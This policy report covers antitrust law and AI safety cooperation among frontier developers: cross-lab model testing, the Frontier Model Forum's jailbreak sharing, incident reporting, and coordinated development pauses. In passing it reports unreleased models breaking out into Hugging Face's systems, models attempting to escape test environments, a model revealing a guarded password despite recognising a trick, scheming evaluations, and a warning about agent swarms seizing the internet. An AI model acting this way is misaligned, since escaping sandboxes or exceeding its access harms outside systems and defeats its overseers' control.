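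Stopping distillation also protects the developers' profits, which makes their safety arguments harder to judge. Meserole told the subcommittee that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and suggested that distillation was part of the cause. It probably was, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of the Chinese developers' own research. Smaller firms have mixed interests in stopping distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. If so, small firms that save money by using Kimi models benefit from a practice that the Forum's members want to stop.

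Competition law may not be the only obstacle. Just Security calls it a central one and reports that in-house lawyers often advise against collaboration, but it also mentions commercial pressure and personal rivalries. The article was written by people who had worked on a proposal to change the law. Their organisation advised the offices of the senators and representatives who introduced a bill in July 2026 to protect this kind of sharing. If Congress passes the bill and the companies still don't discuss distillation, the other explanations will look stronger.

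### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They used the ordinary developer APIs, but each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

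OpenAI (2025) reported the following results for the Claude models:

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying standing instructions when a user pushes against them | Very well, and slightly better than o3 where the two conflicted directly |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Less well than o3 and o4-mini, though grading errors explained part of the gap in one test |
| Avoiding false statements without web search | Refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up |
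| Scheming, or secretly working against what people want | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

Some individual failures are more informative than the scores. In one test, Opus 4 had instructions to protect a password. It recognised in its reasoning that the user was trying to trick it, but revealed the password anyway. A company that relies on a model's written reasoning to judge the model's safety would want to know about this kind of mistake.

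Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models it tested, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave, for example, detailed instructions for making drugs.

The exercise doesn't give a fair ranking. OpenAI knew its own models much better than it knew Claude and had designed its tests around them. For example, people had found the prompts for the conflict test by attacking particular OpenAI models, so Claude's good result may mean only that it has different weaknesses. Both companies also made the tests deliberately difficult, and ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* notes that they weren't trying to recreate normal use. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the science of such tests is "new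 and far from mature", as eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reported.

A more basic limit is that all the models were already on sale, so a rival's findings came too late to delay the model it had tested, though they could improve the next one. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the results came out. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but each company would have to show its main competitor what it was about to launch.

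The exercise still has a clear advantage over the Forum's agreement because anyone can read the results. The hospital firm could learn from OpenAI's report how well a model keeps to standing instructions when a user argues with it, then run a similar test on its own assistant. It gets nothing comparable from the Forum's private exchanges.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have come close to a second round of testing each other's AI. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* described an agreement that the companies had nearly reached.

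### The talks of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing an industry standards body since before the essay appeared.

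By the end of the month, the plan had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, then modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Unlike that regulator, the new body would start without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

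Lehane also said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines. Three months earlier, Meserole had told Congress that competition law was holding back the Forum's members, but he and Lehane were talking about different things. Companies that agree on how to test a model take less legal risk than companies that agree on which customers to turn away. Neither statement shows where the legal limits are, and Lehane was speaking only for OpenAI. Lawyers at the other companies may be more cautious.

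### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 paper, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from two other activities that people often confuse with it. The July 2026 accident, in which unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, illustrates what each would involve.

| Activity | When it happens | Who takes part | In a case like Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, ideally before any harm | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | The developer tells rivals how its models got out, so they can check their own test environments |
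| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria, by a deadline | A company informs an authority, usually because the law requires it | The developer tells the authority what happened and who was affected |
| Incident response | As soon as someone notices the incident | The developer, the victim and any outside experts they need | The developer stops the models, and both companies close the breach and repair the damage |

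The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem automatically creates a duty to report it to the government. It recommends voluntary sharing for near misses, such as a model that tries to leave its test environment and fails, and mandatory reports only for events that meet a precise definition. Otherwise, an authority could get so many reports that it misses the serious ones. The Forum also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, because a company often doesn't know the cause of an accident in the first few days.

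These are sensible points, but the Forum's members would also be the companies required to report, and a narrow definition would save them work and embarrassment. If they alone decide what counts as a near miss, an authority may never learn that there were five failed escapes in a month. One solution is to ask for a short notice quickly and a full explanation later. An authority could also collect anonymous reports of near misses, so that it can see patterns without punishing the companies that report them.

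### Lessons from cybersecurity for smaller firms

Other industries have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. American banks set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) in 1999 to warn one another about cyberattacks, and health care, electricity and other sectors have their own. A member that is attacked reports to the centre. Staff remove details that could identify the victim, add their own analysis and send out an alert.

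An ISAC differs from the Forum mainly in its members, which are organisations in one sector that could be attacked, usually including small ones. The Forum's members are the companies that build the most capable models. The 40-person firm and its hospital customers could join a health-care ISAC and learn about attacks on hospitals, but they would hear about a new jailbreak for their model only if a developer or another member reported it to the centre.

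Small members have depended heavily on subsidies. The MS-ISAC, the centre for American state and local governments, used partial federal funding to offer free membership to thousands of public bodies, including small towns and school districts. When that funding ended in September 2025, the centre began charging fees. An AI centre that relied on fees alone would probably lose many of the firms that most need its help.

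Small members also need time and skill to act on a warning. At the June 2026 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman said that many smaller organisations struggle with basics such as installing software fixes. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, told the same hearing that only 6% (about 90) of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with its Mythos model and disclosed had been fixed. The figure isn't specific to small firms, but it shows that vulnerabilities can be found much faster than they are fixed. A single message with the name of the affected product and the change to make is more useful to a small firm than many technical reports.

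The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security to pass AI security warnings to operators of critical infrastructure. Meserole's written testimony of June 2026 instead recommended strengthening existing channels, because they have members' trust and new institutions take time to build. Strengthening them would be faster, but the Forum's channel reaches only six companies, so someone would still have to connect it to the ISACs.

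A connected system could give different members different amounts of detail. Sending a working jailbreak to thousands of firms would almost certainly leak it to attackers. The Forum's members could therefore receive the full prompt, while a health-care ISAC could tell its members which models are affected and how to protect their products until the developers fix the models.

Until something like this exists, the 40-person firm could ask its developer for a contract term requiring prompt notice of serious weaknesses in the model. The firm needs warnings even more if it runs an open-weight model. In that case, Ergo has an advantage over Kimi K3.1 Pro that the benchmarks don't measure, because Amazon belongs to the Forum and can use what it learns there to improve Ergo's safeguards. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, is not a member.

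## How competition law judges agreements among AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange jailbreaks but avoid discussing how to stop distillation, citing competition law. The law treats the two differently. Rivals can usually share safety information, but they take a much bigger legal risk when they agree on what to sell, when to release it or whom to serve.

### The American test, step by step

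Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, so a court first looks for an agreement. Parallel behaviour alone doesn't prove one, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). If Anthropic decided to test each model for 90 days and OpenAI did the same because customers liked the idea, neither would have broken Section 1.

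An agreement doesn't have to be in writing. A court can infer one from meetings, messages and promises that make sense only if rivals make them too. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched within a day Anthropic's promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Two public promises are probably lawful by themselves, but a plaintiff could combine them with other evidence of an agreement. A lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to slow down (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

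If there is an agreement, the court asks whether it is illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of the parties' intentions or the agreement's effects. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are normally illegal per se. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

A restriction can escape the per se rule if it is ancillary, meaning that it serves a larger legitimate project. Two developers might build a joint testing laboratory and agree that neither will sell its secret test questions. They couldn't run the laboratory properly without that promise. An agreement on the price of their chatbots would still be illegal per se, because they could run the laboratory without it.

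Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example through higher prices, worse products or less innovation. The companies then have to show a benefit to competition, such as a better product than either could make alone. Even if they do, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs rarely succeed in showing the substantial harm required at the first stage.

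### Why safety is a weak defence

The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. When the US government sued, the society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap, hurried work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the prediction was true. Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that "competition itself is unreasonable". The Court added that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the act.

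This is a serious problem for AI developers, because the best argument for cooperating on safety is that competition makes them rush, as in the two-developer game. A developer that said this in court would be applying the engineers' argument about bridges to AI models.

Safety still counts in an agreement's favor when it makes a market work better. Customers can compare models more easily if every model undergoes the same test, and hospitals may buy more AI products if they trust a common certificate. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league can't exist without some agreement between teams, but it still struck the limits down. Developers would have an even harder time defending agreements that address the gravest risks of AI, such as an engineered virus, because the victims may never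 have bought a model and protecting them isn't a benefit to competition.

Antitrust experts disagree about how much room the law leaves for cooperation on AI safety. One panelist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars courts from weighing other benefits against competitive harm, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so. If the agencies accepted safety as a justification, the panelist warned, companies would ask them to accept many other social goals. Another panelist thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Both can be right, because a lot of useful safety work doesn't suppress competition.

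### Five agreements and their risks

The ratings below assume that the leading developers take part, and that they keep prices and sales plans out of their discussions.

| Agreement | Likely test | Legal risk | How a small firm outside it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak | Rule of reason | Low | Attackers turn to its model, which still has the weakness |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Rule of reason | Uncertain, but low with good safeguards | The leaders learn each other's plans and compete less, so it pays more for a model |
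| Adopt a common safety standard | Rule of reason | Uncertain | Buyers start to require a certificate that it can't afford |
| Agree a minimum testing period | Possibly per se | High | It waits longer for a better or cheaper model |
| Refuse service to a customer together | Possibly per se | High | It loses most of the leading closed models at once, perhaps by mistake |

When AI developers tell each other about a jailbreak, they are exchanging technical facts, which isn't illegal per se, and every company that fixes the weakness has a better product. The risk grows if, for example, an engineer adds that the fix will delay the next model until March, because a rival then knows how long it can wait before releasing its own. Developers have no general duty to warn companies outside the group, so a small firm that doesn't get the warning will seldom have grounds to sue.

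**Testing unreleased models.** *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* points out that testers may learn what a rival is about to launch even without seeing a sales plan. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, though this is a guess. Developers could reduce the legal risk by using testers who have no say in product decisions, or an outside laboratory that reports only safety failures.

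**Adopting a safety standard.** Competitors often write standards together, but they can also use standards to keep out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies opposed the approval of plastic conduit (tubing that protects wires) in a US electrical code, arguing that it was a fire hazard. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of the steel companies. One of the Chamber's experts warned of such "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

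An AI standard is less likely to break competition law if it is voluntary, open to small firms, and sets a result to achieve rather than a method that only large companies can afford. A US statute gives standards organisations rule-of-reason treatment and lower damages if their process is open and balanced, but it doesn't extend this protection to the companies that take part. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore lack the protection even if their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI qualified for it.

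Suppose three developers promise each other not to sell a model until they have tested it for 90 days. This restricts output, since each could otherwise release sooner. The developers could point out that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule for unfamiliar arrangements, and that a common period helps buyers compare products. But a label showing how long each company had tested its model would also help buyers, without stopping anyone from releasing early. If a law required 90 days of testing, the developers could comply without an agreement.

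An AI developer can normally close a customer's account for its own reasons. If developers jointly refuse a customer, that is a group boycott, which courts may condemn per se when the companies have market power or control something a competitor needs. Two Supreme Court cases bear closely on distillation. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court held the agreement illegal and said it would be illegal even if the copying were itself unlawful. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed cement companies to share facts about builders who tricked them into delivering more cement than a job needed.

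Developers therefore face less legal risk if they share evidence of fraudulent accounts and each decides for itself what to do. A common blocklist that they all promise to follow is much more like the dress designers' agreement. It is uncertain how closely modern courts would follow the cement case, because it is a century old and the AI market is far more concentrated than many others.

The same tests apply when small firms cooperate. If the 40-person hospital firm and nine similar firms negotiated jointly with a model developer, a court would probably use the rule of reason and find little harm, as long as the group bought a small share of all API access. But the ten firms couldn't legally agree on what to charge hospitals.

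### Getting an answer before starting

American companies can try to reduce their legal risk in three main ways before they cooperate.

| Route | What the companies do | How long it takes | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | Describe a proposed project in writing and supply documents | Often months | The department's present intention: not to sue, to sue, or no answer |
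| FTC advisory opinion | Give the full facts of a proposed project; the question usually has to be new or important | Often months | Advice that the FTC can later withdraw |
| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Sign a contract and notify both agencies within 90 days | Work can start at once | Liability for actual damages instead of triple damages |

A business review letter or an advisory opinion doesn't protect a company from private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The Justice Department can also change its mind, and if it declines to answer, the companies may look riskier than before they asked. Developers had apparently not requested a review by November 2025, possibly because they feared this outcome, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*.

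The agencies can work faster when they want to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the law firm Pillsbury, they issued a joint statement on helpful collaboration and aimed to answer health-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make a similar promise for AI safety without a new law. Seven days would be too slow for responding to an urgent jailbreak, but quick enough for a joint testing programme that takes months to plan.

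The third route, under the research act, protects companies that carry out joint research, testing or exchanges of research information under a contract. A court must apply the rule of reason, whether or not the companies have notified anyone. Notification also reduces the damages from triple the harm to the harm itself. Suppose a lawyer sees a 1% chance that a court will find that joint testing caused $100 million of harm. With triple damages, the expected cost is $3 million, so a project worth $2 million would not be worthwhile. With notification, the expected cost is $1 million, and the project would go ahead.

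Just Security argues that this route generally won't be available to AI researchers, because their work moves too fast for formal contracts. That is a good objection when two engineers want to share findings the same afternoon, but it is weaker for regular cooperation, because one standing contract could cover many later tests. A larger drawback is that the act excludes agreements to restrict sales or divide markets, and exchanges of price or marketing information that the project doesn't need, so it would help with joint testing but not with the 90-day rule or the blocklist. The agencies also publish the companies' names and the project's general aims, which might reveal a secret plan.

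### The guidelines that disappeared

For more than 20 years, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2000. They explained when the agencies would treat a restriction as ancillary and created "safety zones" for projects that were very unlikely to harm competition. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

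The first zone would not have covered a project that joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because their combined share of the API market is far above 20%. The ten small firms that wanted to negotiate together would probably have qualified. Small firms therefore lost a clear rule when the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, while the main loss for large developers was an explanation of how officials thought.

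The agencies said the guidelines were out of date and did not address technologies such as AI. They published no replacement and told businesses to study the statutes and court decisions, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. Berger, a lawyer at Steptoe, reports that Ferguson later said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

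On 23 February 2026, the FTC and DOJ asked for comments on new guidance. The FTC wanted views on joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, data sharing and other subjects. Officials were planning to issue new guidelines, according to *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (Perlman, 2026).

Several think tanks used the consultation to ask for help with AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, proposed a safe harbour for safety and security work. It also asked the agencies to update their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which remains in force. That statement concentrates on technical details such as attackers' internet addresses and is poorly suited to jailbreaks or poisoned training data.

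The institute also wanted its safe harbour to cover hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. This goes too far, because a low hallucination rate is a good reason to choose one model over another, and developers should compete on it. A safe harbour for joint work on hallucinations would need to prevent developers from agreeing to stop competing to reduce them.

The other submissions mostly asked for more certainty without blanket immunity:

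- The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, proposed the rule of reason for joint standards and safety tests, with safe harbours where appropriate. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel who wrote to the agencies for the centre, would exclude agreements on prices, output, wages or customers.
- TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, supplied draft wording that would count long-term innovation as a benefit of cooperation.
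- The American Action Forum, another think tank, supported guidance on AI and information exchange but warned against overly detailed rules.
- RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Law Reform Institute also asked for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security.

In July 2026, the agencies were still revising the guidelines (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). They had issued nothing on AI security by early August, when Just Security published its article. In mid-November, most of the Chamber's experts still opposed a special exemption, and several asked for guidance or prompt business review letters. The agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute. But they can also withdraw it easily, as they did in 2024, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

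### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty on competition bans agreements that restrict competition by their object or their effect. It also covers looser coordination, which EU lawyers call a concerted practice. A single meeting at which one developer reveals its planned release date could be enough. Restrictions by object resemble the American per se category, because the authority doesn't have to prove that they caused harm. Unlike in the United States, however, companies can in principle defend even these agreements. Under Article 101(3), they must show that an agreement

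- improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- gives consumers a fair share of the benefit
- restricts competition no more than necessary
- leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

Three developers with a 90-day testing rule could argue that safer models are technical progress. They would probably fail on the third condition, because a label would restrict competition less, and perhaps on the fourth if every leading developer joined. The EU's highest court has accepted some restrictions for a public purpose, such as a Dutch rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants (*Wouters*, 2002). In 2023, it made clear that this exception doesn't cover restrictions by object.

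The EU also exempts whole categories of research agreements, including some joint technical testing. Competitors generally qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and each must have access to the final results. Two small model developers could easily qualify, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined share of 67%, based on Menlo's 2025 figures for the API market. Exceeding the limit doesn't automatically make an agreement illegal, but the companies would need their own evidence that it satisfies Article 101(3).

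The European Commission's horizontal guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, offer a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards that are voluntary, open to all and leave companies free to do better. Such a standard must also avoid a significant rise in price or fall in quality, unless the participants have no more than 20% of the market. Constantin describes this as the EU's only soft safe harbour for standards between competitors. But under the guidelines, ordinary technical standards also normally raise no concern if the process is open and transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. An AI safety standard could meet those conditions.

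Companies must not agree to do no more than a minimum standard requires. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler reported the cartel and paid no fine. If AI developers agreed to run the same ten safety tests and no others, they would risk breaking competition law in the same way.

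Constantin also notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Companies now assess their own agreements and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they get it seriously wrong. The Commission can still issue informal guidance on new questions. In April 2020, for example, it sent drug companies a comfort letter so that they could cooperate to prevent shortages of hospital medicines. It may be less sympathetic to AI developers that want to compete less. In September 2026, the EU's antitrust chief said that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

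British law has a similar exemption for research and, in the Competition Act 1998, nearly the same test as EU law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further on the environment. Under its 2023 guidance on green agreements, it normally counts only benefits to people who buy the products concerned, but for agreements that fight climate change it counts benefits to all UK consumers. The CMA also invites companies to discuss their plans, and it won't fine them later if they told it everything relevant and it raised no concerns.

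This approach would make a large difference to AI safety. Suppose a testing agreement costs business customers £20 million in delays, saves them £15 million in accidents, and prevents £50 million of harm to other people in Britain. Under the ordinary test, the agreement fails the second condition because it leaves customers £5 million worse off. If the CMA counted benefits to everyone, the total of £65 million would outweigh the cost.

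The CMA's reasons for treating climate change differently partly apply to AI. A dangerous virus or a large cyberattack would harm people far beyond a developer's customers. But companies can measure carbon emissions much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an AI disaster, so developers could easily exaggerate the benefits of an agreement. The green guidance doesn't apply to other social goals, so the CMA would have to decide to extend the idea to AI. It could start by offering informal advice, which would be useful even if the CMA kept the ordinary test.

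### Does legal doubt stop developers from cooperating?

Developers have complained about unclear competition law for years. In June 2023, Anthropic asked US officials to explain which kinds of safety coordination were allowed, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Just Security, predicted in 2024 that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would allow little contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. A start-up may be even more cautious because it has less money for legal advice.

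Much of this evidence comes from people who want to change the law or companies that would benefit from looser rules. Nobody has published a count of the projects that lawyers stopped. Better evidence comes from cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce antitrust law, found in 2014 that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies thought most of this sharing was lawful.

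Others think developers are exaggerating the problem. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September 2026) that existing law leaves more room for safety work than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Forum's members also signed their information-sharing agreement only three months after the old guidelines were withdrawn, so the law may have slowed them down but didn't stop them.

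Rivalry explains some gaps better than others. A developer has an obvious commercial reason to hide an unreleased model from its main competitor, even if the law allows joint testing. Rivalry doesn't explain the silence on distillation nearly as well, because the leading developers all lose business to copies and could all gain by acting together. Distillation also carries a higher legal risk, so the lawyers' explanation is more convincing. For jailbreaks, the legal risk is low, and a developer that receives warnings but sends none is more likely to be free-riding.

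Two developers could also test the legal explanation by submitting a detailed plan for joint tests of unreleased models to the Justice Department and asking for a business review letter. In September 2026, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, Law360 reported. If the department refused to answer or took a year, the developers would have much stronger evidence that the law was holding them back.

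## Agreements to delay AI models and the dispute over an antitrust exemption

If two developers asked the US Justice Department about running joint safety tests, they might well get a favourable answer, but they would be much less likely to get one about agreeing on when to release their models. A delay can give testers time to find a dangerous fault, but it also keeps a product from customers who want it. In 2026, the heads of several leading developers spoke in favour of slowing down, four consumers sued over an alleged agreement to do so, and members of Congress proposed an exemption from antitrust law.

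### How a coordinated delay would work

Developers planning a joint delay have to settle what triggers it, what it covers, how they will check on one another and what ends it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would work roughly like this:

1. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers.
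3. The others stop developing similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Step 3 is the most demanding for a developer, because the developer has to stop work over a fault in a rival's model. Developers will want a precise definition of "similar" before signing.

An agreement to delay AI models could cover only releases or training as well. Felstead cites a finding by the evaluator METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer that holds back a release for 60 days but keeps training could end the delay with an in-house model that handles tasks about 1.4 times as long. A release delay protects the public from misuse of the new model but does much less to prevent accidents inside the company, such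 as OpenAI's Hugging Face accident.

Training is also much harder to check than a public release, because it happens in private data centres. Anthropic's research institute, which Felstead quotes, wants several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others have stopped. The developers would probably need outside evaluators working inside each company.

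A delay can end on a fixed date or when the models are safe enough. A date is easy to check, but it may come before the safety problem is fixed. A safety threshold ties the delay more closely to the danger, but someone has to decide whether a model has met it. If the developers vote on this, those that are behind have a reason to prolong the leader's delay.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. Leicht prefers pacing to a complete pause, after which developers might have to resume from a worse position. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use the word to mean controlling when developers build AI above a set level of capability, either in one country or worldwide.

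### Why the law sees a limit on output

Competitors that agree to hold back their products are limiting output, which American courts normally condemn per se. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

- **Separate decisions:** Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. The risk is low because they have no agreement.
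- **A common auditor:** Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.
- **A formal agreement:** The developers promise one another to pause. This carries the highest risk.

Written commitments, notices, inspections and penalties help developers trust one another to keep to a delay, but they also make the delay easier to attack in court because they are excellent evidence of an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder for a plaintiff to prove, but developers would find it easier to break.

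### From the July statement to the lawsuit

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused, according to Felstead.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate delay. A joint request like this is legally safe because the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby the government together since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

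By then, OpenAI had already paused its own model training. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face accident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now, for two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm of AI agents in the Hugging Face accident might be able to take over the entire internet by assembling a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

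The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

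*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the four companies agreed to slow AI down. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It includes Amodei's written statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

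A public proposal and some friendly replies are weak evidence of an agreement. A private message showing that one company moved a release date because another had promised to do the same would be much stronger evidence. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand any such messages. They will probably ask about the talks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had begun before the essay, although those talks reportedly concerned safety standards.

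The plaintiffs also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them, such as by leaving them with older models than they would otherwise have had. Six days was very little time for that to happen. In general, private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can seek triple damages and a court order against the agreement. When the agreement is to delay a model, the order could be the bigger threat, because it might force the companies to abandon the agreement before testing was finished.

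### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Smaller-scale research continues.

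This was a unilateral delay, like OpenAI's pause in the summer. Neither delay breaks Section 1 of the Sherman Act unless someone proves that the company had a deal with a rival. The wording of an announcement still matters, because the FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's research institute had written that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, which is closer to such an invitation. Amodei described the November measures as voluntary and unilateral, which is much safer legally.

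One company's delay has little effect. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about a twentieth of the delay's length. That is only a model's estimate, but a small effect makes sense because Anthropic's competitors can keep going.

In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

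### What the Schiff–Banks bill would protect

Congress had a narrower proposal before it. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides leading it in the House. The bill would exempt some cooperation from antitrust law if it addresses at least one of six risks:

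- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation under their control, steals, distils, builds or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
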